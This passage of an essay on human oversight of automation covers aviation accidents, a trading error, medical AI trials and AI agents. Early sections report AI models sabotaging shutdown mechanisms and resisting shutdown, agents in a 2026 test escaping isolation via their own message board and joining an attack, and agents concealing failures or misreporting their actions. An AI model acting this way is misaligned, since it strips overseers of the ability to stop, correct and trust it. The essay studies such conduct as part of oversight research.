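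He applies the framework to a dispute from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. Anthropic was technically able to cut off access, but the parties disagreed about who should hold the authority, what evidence was sufficient, and whose judgement of the danger should prevail.

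Perez disagrees with Crootof and colleagues about the human in the loop. He thinks a stop need not involve a person, and that the safest design is sometimes a machine that halts itself and only then calls someone, much like the repetition limit in RTS 6. He surveyed AI laws and found few binding duties to make systems stoppable. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at several points, emergency powers for public authorities over computing infrastructure, and fallback measures for when a stop fails.

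Regulation of this kind is expensive and needs an agency that knows the technology. Crootof and colleagues concede that their models come from industries where failures often kill or injure people, and that such heavy rules may be harder to justify elsewhere. Specifying a display is also difficult when the same system may write code and book flights.

### How far general AI differs

An engineer certifying an autopilot can list its modes and test each of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can do this for an AI agent, because developers build agents to work out for themselves how to do tasks that no one has specified step by step. Much of the checking therefore has to happen while the agent is running and producing plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages faster than a person can read them.

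The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the job done. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission to continue develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues fear that heavy use also weakens the skills overseers need. Bainbridge made this argument in 1983, but here it applies to a wider range of skills, including critical reading and analysis. If developers train later models on feedback from tired overseers, the agents may get worse too.

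A more basic difference is that an AI agent may act against its overseers. Perez notes that a train resists stopping only through momentum. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in emissions tests because the company's managers and engineers had designed them to. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

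In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test set up their own message board and got out onto the internet. Some 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards. Perez cautions that experiments with contrived dilemmas show what agents can do but don't measure how often they do it. In a set of realistic, harmless scenarios, agents resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time.

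Perez draws on railways and chemical plants, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and preserving their skills, which are familiar remedies in automation research, so neither dismisses the older fields. But their evidence undermines the assumption, common to all three precedents, that the machine may break down but will not act to evade its controls.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people exaggerate the difference. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system that misreads its instructions or lacks common sense would fail in minor tasks long before anybody gave it power over important ones.

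They also reject the choice between perfecting the model's values and having a person approve every action, because engineers have many methods in between. These include audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and the security principle of giving each program only the access it needs, and none of them requires the model to be trustworthy. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) supports part of this case. It argues that decades of research on disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island offer clear lessons for AI, provided that designers study the whole system and not just the reliability of its components.

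The July incident gives some support to both sides. The agents defeated the controls OpenAI placed around them, which no autopilot has done. Yet Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez himself observes that a model only produces output, which ordinary software has to carry out. Somebody can revoke that software's passwords or cut its connection, whatever the model outputs.

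Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI systems must be proven before they are given power looks weaker. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no published results from internal safety tests.

The case for a sharp break also applies to fewer AI systems than it may seem to. A program that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers produces one result at a time and cannot resist human control. Many systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk are of this kind, and doctors' experience with diagnostic software is a fairly close match for them.

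### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five questions, most of which evidence can at least partly answer:

- Do people notice when a machine is wrong, and do they overrule it in the right cases?
- Should a machine ever be able to overrule the person in charge, and if so, when?
- Can somebody stop a running system before it does serious harm, without causing new harm by stopping it?
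- If a person was supposed to check the machine and harm still results, who should answer for it?
- Which of the conditions that make control work in cockpits, hospitals and trading firms exist for general AI, and can the law create the missing ones?

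## Whether people notice and correct a machine's mistakes

To correct a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and respond in time. The crews of Air France flight 447 and of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft knew almost immediately that they had a problem, but still lost control. In medical experiments, people often don't even notice that the software's advice is wrong. Yet the largest trial of AI in breast cancer screening found that radiologists did better with the software than without it.

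### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, flight 447 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro towards Paris. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit when the airspeed probes iced up and the autopilot disconnected. One co-pilot took the controls at once, and eleven seconds after the disconnection the other said that they had lost the airspeed readings. The flight recorders stopped 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

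The crew had less than a minute to respond. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and began to stall. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the hand-over, it was probably too late to recover. The false speed readings had lasted about a minute at most. If the pilots had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely until the correct readings came back.

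No message told the pilots that the computers had rejected the speed data. They saw only the consequences, in a quickly changing list of fault messages. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning later became misleading, because the computers ignored the sensors that trigger it whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. It went silent in the deepest part of the stall and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

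Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but at low altitude and when they expected them. Other crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise had also often failed to apply the correct procedure and had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false, so it is hard to blame the accident on two unusually weak pilots. The accident fits Bainbridge's warning that skills fade while a machine does the work, although the confusing displays may have mattered just as much.

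### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Unlike the automation on flight 447, which disconnected when its data became unreliable, the automation on the 737 MAX kept acting on false data. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. A reading from just one of the two sensors for this angle could activate it.

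The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes a sensor failure on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, when one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. Over about six minutes, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes, which they countered only in part. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a similar failure on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed 157.

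Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column, and would follow a memorised procedure if the problem persisted. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This rating helped determine how strict the design requirements were.

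Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, but it only reproduced the stabiliser movement MCAS would cause, not the failed sensor. In the real flights, that failure also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. It compared the crews' difficulties with those on flight 447, where the messages had not led the pilots to the right procedure either.

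Boeing also had some evidence that pilots could be slow to respond. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the company assumed a response within about four seconds, although its own test pilots had taken more than ten. Fortune (2020), citing a House committee report, dates one such test to 2012. That test's pilot concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic".

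A different crew had survived the same sensor fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor too, but their aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The recorded data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS then lowered the nose once more.

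One of three crews landed safely, which shows that a person can correct the machine, but a safety case that depends on this correction needs nearly every crew to succeed. The FAA ordered a revised procedure for this failure nine days after the Lion Air crash, but the Ethiopian aircraft still crashed four months later.

### What Congress and the FAA changed

The FAA (2020) allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned the software. MCAS now uses both sensors, activates only once for each event, and stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. A separate monitor detects and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands from the flight computers. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed more training. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how promptly the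 crew carries out an emergency procedure.

Congress addressed the assumption in a law passed in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, the FAA may not certify a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or other technical validation. According to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office, the FAA must also verify the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates certification of safety-critical features such as flight controls.

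The rule on response times takes effect only once the FAA has issued related regulations. The FAA (2021) began with a project to review research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to revise its guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025, about seven years after the first crash. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

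Congress also required new airliner designs to have an alerting system that helps the crew decide what to deal with first. The requirement has applied since December 2022, except to designs submitted for certification before 27 December 2020.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require test data on how quickly overseers respond or how many errors they catch.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

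Researchers can measure how often people miss a machine's mistakes by planting errors in an experiment and counting how many the participants notice. Accident investigations cannot show how often this happens.

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right category 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent.

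Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The result probably overstates the danger to patients, because a radiologist who picks a neighbouring category does not necessarily miss a cancer.

Bauer cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians each looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the mistakes they made with AI. Bauer treats this as the kind of failure that the AI Act foresees but cannot prevent.

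The same study also found that average accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent without AI to 96.4 per cent with it, so the share of wrong diagnoses fell from 12.8 to 3.6 per cent. If automation bias caused 45.5 per cent of the remaining mistakes, it led to errors in about 1.6 per cent of all diagnoses. The software therefore prevented far more mistakes than it caused. A high share of errors due to automation bias can simply mean that few other errors are left.

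Training may not do much to protect doctors from a machine's mistakes. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. One group received sound advice in every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second scored 73.3 per cent.

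This is discouraging for the AI Act's awareness requirement, since these doctors had more preparation than most overseers are likely to get. The trial was small, however, and the cases were on paper. Doctors may be more careful with a real patient. They may also be less careful with a good commercial product, which would give them fewer reasons for doubt than software that is wrong half the time.

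### Screening with AI in Sweden and Germany

The best evidence in favour of people working with software comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas.

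Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, but it gives some assurance that using AI to detect more cancers did not lead radiologists to miss others. Interim results had shown that the AI group needed 44 per cent less reading work.

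This trial is much stronger evidence than the experiments for deciding whether to use the system. It was large and randomised, involved real patients, and followed the women long enough to count the cancers missed in each group. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because nobody planted wrong scores to measure how often radiologists overruled the software when they should have. If the software gave a woman with cancer a low score, only one radiologist would look at her mammogram instead of two. The improvement may have come mostly from the software directing attention to the right images, even if the radiologists rarely corrected it.

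A German mammography study by Eisemann and colleagues (2025) covered about 463,000 women. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Detection was higher with the software, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7 without it. The software's "safety net" worked only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious. If the software rated the same image highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 3,959 alerts and rejected the rest, and the alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

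These radiologists evidently did not accept everything the machine produced. They had already formed an opinion when they saw its alerts, whereas the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggestion along with the image. This timing may partly explain the different results, though the German radiologists also knew their decisions would affect patients. Some of the alerts they rejected may have been correct.

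The findings of the experiments and the screening studies are compatible. If a doctor follows the software too readily, but the software is right more often than the doctor would be alone, patients are better off on average even though the doctor is a poor safeguard when the software fails. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system will care mostly about the average, but a regulator that accepts a risky system because a doctor will check it needs to know how the doctor performs in those failures.

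### Skill after months of assistance

The Swedish trial also does not show what happens to radiologists who use such software for years. The most direct evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Earlier randomised trials had mostly found that doctors detect more adenomas when AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

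Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI once they were used to having it. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

A fall of six percentage points within months is large, particularly as the 19 doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, and changes over the same period in the patients, the workload or the choice of which colonoscopies to do without AI could account for part of the fall. The study also measured what doctors find on their own, not whether they notice what the AI overlooks. Still, doctors who search less well alone will probably also be worse at spotting adenomas that the software misses.

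AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* reports that the FAA's remedy is for pilots to fly by hand more often, including on ordinary flights. Passengers lose very little when a pilot does this in good weather. Hospitals could similarly switch the software off for some patients, but those patients would lose whatever benefit it brings.

### People who supervise AI agents

Evidence on AI agents is newer and comes mainly from programming. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study from the same year, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with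 5 per cent for new users.

These users seem to move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. This could be complacency or a sensible decision to save attention for when it is needed. The higher rate of interruptions fits the second explanation better, but the figures do not include how many of the agents' mistakes the users caught.

Programmers can be demanding reviewers. In a 2025 study by the evaluation organisation METR, 16 experienced developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They were working on software projects they knew so well that they could see at once when a suggestion did not fit. AI has improved a great deal since METR collected the data in early 2025, so the same developers would probably accept more today.

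Mitchell and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an experienced developer relies too much on an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. They also report that developers assume code is correct if it passes its automated tests, and that readers take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. An agent's own report cannot reliably replace checking, since agents sometimes conceal failures or give misleading explanations of their actions.

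Checking everything can be impractical even for simple outputs. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to supervise an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on those answers or on students close to a grade boundary. The workshops did not measure how many errors either approach caught. A reviewer who looks only where errors are likely will also miss the unexpected ones.

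### What review is worth when errors are rare

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 2 per cent of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound outputs. The reviewer therefore stops 12 of the 20 wrong outputs, lets 8 through, and rejects 49 of the 980 sound ones.

The reviewer has rejected 61 outputs, but only about one in five of those rejections was justified. Review has raised the number of mistakes from 20 to 57, counting the 8 errors that got through and the 49 sound outputs that the reviewer rejected. Review can still be worthwhile if letting an error through is much worse than rejecting a sound output, as a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

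Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile if an error that gets through costs at least

(1 − p) × f / (p × h)

times as much as a wrong rejection. In the example this is 49 / 12, or about 4.

If the developer then improves the system until only 0.2 per cent of its outputs are wrong, the 1,000 outputs contain 2 errors. A reviewer who stays equally attentive catches 1.2 of them on average and still rejects about 50 sound outputs. An error would have to be about 42 times as harmful as a wrong rejection for the review to be worthwhile. At one minute per output, the reviewer would work almost 14 hours for each error caught, compared with 1.4 hours before.

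The reviewer will probably not stay equally attentive. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) gave radiologists the same mammograms in two settings. The radiologists missed 12 per cent of the cancers when half the images showed cancer, and 30 per cent when the images were slipped into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. People who seldom find anything tend to search less thoroughly and to need more evidence before they raise an alarm, so they may also reject fewer sound outputs. The last two rows of the table use invented figures for a less attentive reviewer.

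| Errors in the outputs | Errors caught by the reviewer | Sound outputs wrongly rejected | Caught per 1,000 | Missed per 1,000 | Wrong rejections per 1,000 | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 8 | 49 | 4 |
| 0.2% | 60% | 5% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 50 | 42 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 5% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 50 | 83 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 1% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 10 | 17 |

Even with the inattentive reviewer, the better system lets through 1.4 errors instead of 8. Declining vigilance is therefore a poor reason to keep a worse machine. But it does mean that the reviewer adds less as the machine improves, and that a safety case based on the reviewer still catching 60 per cent of errors is wrong.

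The example also shows why approval rates are hard to interpret. The first reviewer approves 939 of the 1,000 outputs, or about 94 per cent, which is close to the rate among Claude Code users. A reviewer who rejected 6 per cent of the outputs at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about one of the 20 errors.

An organisation can find out which kind of reviewer it has by planting errors, as the EDPS recommends. If it adds 50 known errors to the 1,000 outputs and the reviewer finds 30, the catch rate is about 60 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which should help to keep the reviewer alert. But the planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, and somebody has to remove any that the reviewer misses before they do harm.

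### When checking works

Reviewers do best when they can judge the case without the machine's help. A radiologist has the image, and a developer who has worked on a program for years knows how it should behave, but a manager who sees only an applicant's score has nothing to compare it with. It probably also helps if reviewers commit to a judgement before seeing the output, as in the German safety net, although this saves less time than starting from the machine's answer.

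People also need enough time to notice a mistake, understand it and correct it. The crew of flight 447 noticed the hand-over immediately but would have needed to understand it within a minute, amid conflicting alarms. When a failure can develop that fast, an automatic response of the kind Bainbridge wanted, as in the redesigned MCAS, is a better remedy than another warning or more training.

Checking is easier to justify when a wrong rejection takes little effort to correct. In screening, further tests clear most of the women a radiologist recalls by mistake. In the calculation, a second person could review the 61 rejected outputs far more quickly than all 1,000. Sending them back to the same system would achieve much less, because it would probably repeat its answers.

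The hardest condition for general AI law to meet is that somebody must be able to find out later whether the person or the machine was right. Biopsies and follow-up reveal which mammograms showed cancer, so hospitals can measure the accuracy of both the software and the radiologists. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that many decisions covered by the AI Act have no agreed correct outcome to compare with the overseer's decision. In hiring, nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Planted errors can show whether a reviewer notices an obvious fault, such as a score based on another person's record, but not whether the reviewer judges borderline applicants any better than the machine does.

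## When the machine may overrule the person

A person who can overrule a machine can do so when the machine is right, or can click past a warning that should have stopped them. Aviation, trading and medicine all limit people's control for this reason. Pilots must follow a collision-avoidance system even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Trading firms block some orders whatever the trader wants, and some hospital software blocks certain prescriptions.

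### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen. A German controller saw the danger and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

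Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two equipped aircraft are about to come too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call this instruction a resolution advisory.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructed the last minute before the Tupolev and the 757 collided. The controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's captain obeyed at once. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot objected that the system said "climb", and was told that the controller was guiding them down. The controller knew nothing of either advisory and repeated his instruction to descend. The 757's crew reported their descent,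 but the controller missed the message because another aircraft was calling on a second frequency. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, and all 71 people on board died.

The aircraft collided because each crew followed its training, and their airlines had taught different rules about whether TCAS or the controller had priority. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that the Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The 757's operator had trained its pilots to follow TCAS even when it contradicted the controller. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would not have collided. If both had ignored it, the 757 would have stayed level and the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

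A near miss over Japan had exposed the same problem 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew complied despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while a DC-10 also descended, following its own TCAS. The pilots could see each other and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japan's recommendations reached ICAO a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

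### A duty to follow the machine

ICAO's strengthened procedures took effect in November 2003. The current European wording appears in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre.

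The machine therefore overrules the controller completely, but the captain only in part. The CAA's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision. But the exception for danger is narrow. EASA has warned that some crews read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory when they could see the other aircraft. A pilot who does this cannot know what the other crew has been told to do, and may steer into their path. Giving the machine priority makes sense here because the two TCAS units can coordinate within seconds, faster than the two crews could.

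Pilots often fail to follow the rule precisely. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a 2021 figure from this research showing that crews responded correctly to 58.7 per cent of advisories. In another 29.8 per cent they responded too weakly, and in the rest they did nothing, overreacted or did the opposite. Crews responded correctly to only about a third of simple instructions to climb or descend.

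These figures depend heavily on the definition of a correct response. *What's going on up there?*, an earlier paper by Drozdowski and Michalski, counted only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. The original method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. But the standard allows pilots five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight needs about three more to reach that speed, so even a pilot who responded exactly as expected could narrowly fail. The later report added a method that allows for this. Much of the measured failure consists of slow or weak responses, and the researchers did not investigate the reasons. They found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, while incorrect ones reduced it.

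Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, though pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of advisories. This shows that pilots accept the function, though the figure comes from Airbus, which sells it.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot push through

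In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the wing and tail surfaces and can therefore limit what the pilot does. Airbus (2023) traces its use of such limits on all critical aspects of flight to the A320, introduced in 1988. In normal operation, the pilot cannot exceed set angles of pitch and bank, or a set load factor, which is the force on the aircraft as a multiple of gravity (g). Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* adds that the crew cannot simply select the mode without these protections.

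Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft instead warn the pilot and resist inputs that would exceed the aircraft's design limits. Airways describes "soft stops" that a pilot can feel through the controls, along with visual and audible alerts. In an emergency, the pilot can push through the stops and take the aircraft beyond those limits. Boeing's stated philosophy is that the pilot has final authority.

A hard limit spares the pilot from judging how hard to pull in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the control all the way back, and the computers will hold the aircraft near the steepest climb it can safely make. Without the limit, a frightened pilot might pull too hard and stall the aircraft.

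Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Aviation Today (1999) reported that Ron Rogers, an A320 captain at the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted pilots to be able to exceed the usual 2.5 g. He argued that excessive force may damage the aircraft, but less than hitting the ground would. Pilots who agreed with him cited a China Airlines 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew recovered with a pull of around 5 g and landed the badly damaged aircraft in San Francisco.

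That flight also supports the case for hard limits. Investigators found that the captain had been preoccupied with the engine and had not properly monitored the instruments, and a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the aircraft from rolling over. Accident statistics do not show which design is safer, because both companies' aircraft are very safe and differ in many other ways. The choice depends on whether pilots more often need to exceed a limit or exceed it by mistake, and emergencies of this kind are too rare to estimate that well.

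### Citigroup's $444 billion order

A single trading mistake tested warnings, fixed limits and human monitoring. On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. Two British regulators investigated what happened next, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give almost minute-by-minute accounts.

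A spreadsheet tool for assembling the basket of shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order system. The system had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

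The trader then checked the size of the basket in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software substituted a price of minus 1 and the field displayed minus 58 million. The trader took this for the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override all at once without scrolling, and did. One of the soft blocks was meant to catch baskets worth more than $100 million, but without market data it could not display the total, and its message was at the bottom of the list. A final confirmation window did show the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

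The hard blocks cancelled individual orders worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. Other automatic controls acted once the orders reached the firm's electronic trading system.

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
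| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The firm sold far less than the orders allowed because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. Even so, a major European share index fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes.

The staff assigned to monitor trading did not stop it. The team that normally watched internal orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders while its staff phoned colleagues and read news services to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts it should have shown. This team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trading had ended, and followed up four hours later.

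The trader found the mistake after opening a separate risk system at 09:07, according to the PRA to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on shares rising, but it showed a bet of $800 million on them falling, and that figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering them. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. The two regulators later fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

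The FCA and PRA accounts differ in two places. The FCA (2024) announced that controls had blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to the algorithm, while the PRA refers to $196 billion of erroneous orders in the trading system. The regulators were counting at different points, because the trading system rejected $7 billion on arrival. Their accounts of the second team's alerts are less consistent. The FCA describes the filtered messages as information alerts about large orders, whereas the PRA says in its summary that the software removed 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

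The soft blocks stopped nothing. The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket's value, but they applied only to single orders, and the firm had no hard block for the basket as a whole. Its New York desk had used a basket limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order. The firm added a basket limit there eleven days after the incident and cut the limit for single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

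Another control suspended trading in a share once its price moved too far. The firm had relaxed the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it, so the control suspended only eight orders. Even with a fixed limit, people still have to choose the right quantity to limit, set a sensible figure and review it.

The trader finally caught the error, which is good evidence for keeping a person involved but not for relying on one. The trader noticed it while checking something else, in a different system with independent data. The algorithm also sold slowly enough to leave time to act. If it had sold everything at once, noticing the error at 09:07 would have been far too late.

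### When a hospital computer refuses

Medical software can also block a doctor's order, and a wrong refusal can hurt the patient. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested such a block in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The blood thinner warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding when patients take it with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At two hospitals in Philadelphia, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to a near-absolute block on ordering the two drugs together or to usual practice.

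Clinicians gave up the order after 57 per cent of the blocks, compared with 13.5 per cent of the cases in the control group. The block was more effective, but the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. A trader whose order is blocked by mistake can usually enter it again later, at some cost, but a patient with a serious infection may not be able to wait.

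Warnings that clinicians can override also work in some settings. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. An AI system checked the clinicians' notes and interrupted them only when it detected a serious problem. One interruption about one patient is much easier to take seriously than 711 warnings in a single window. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

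### When AI does better without the doctor

A drug block enforces a rule that people wrote in advance. Whether diagnostic AI may overrule a doctor is a harder question, because the AI produces its own answer for each case and may be right more often than the doctor who can reject that answer.
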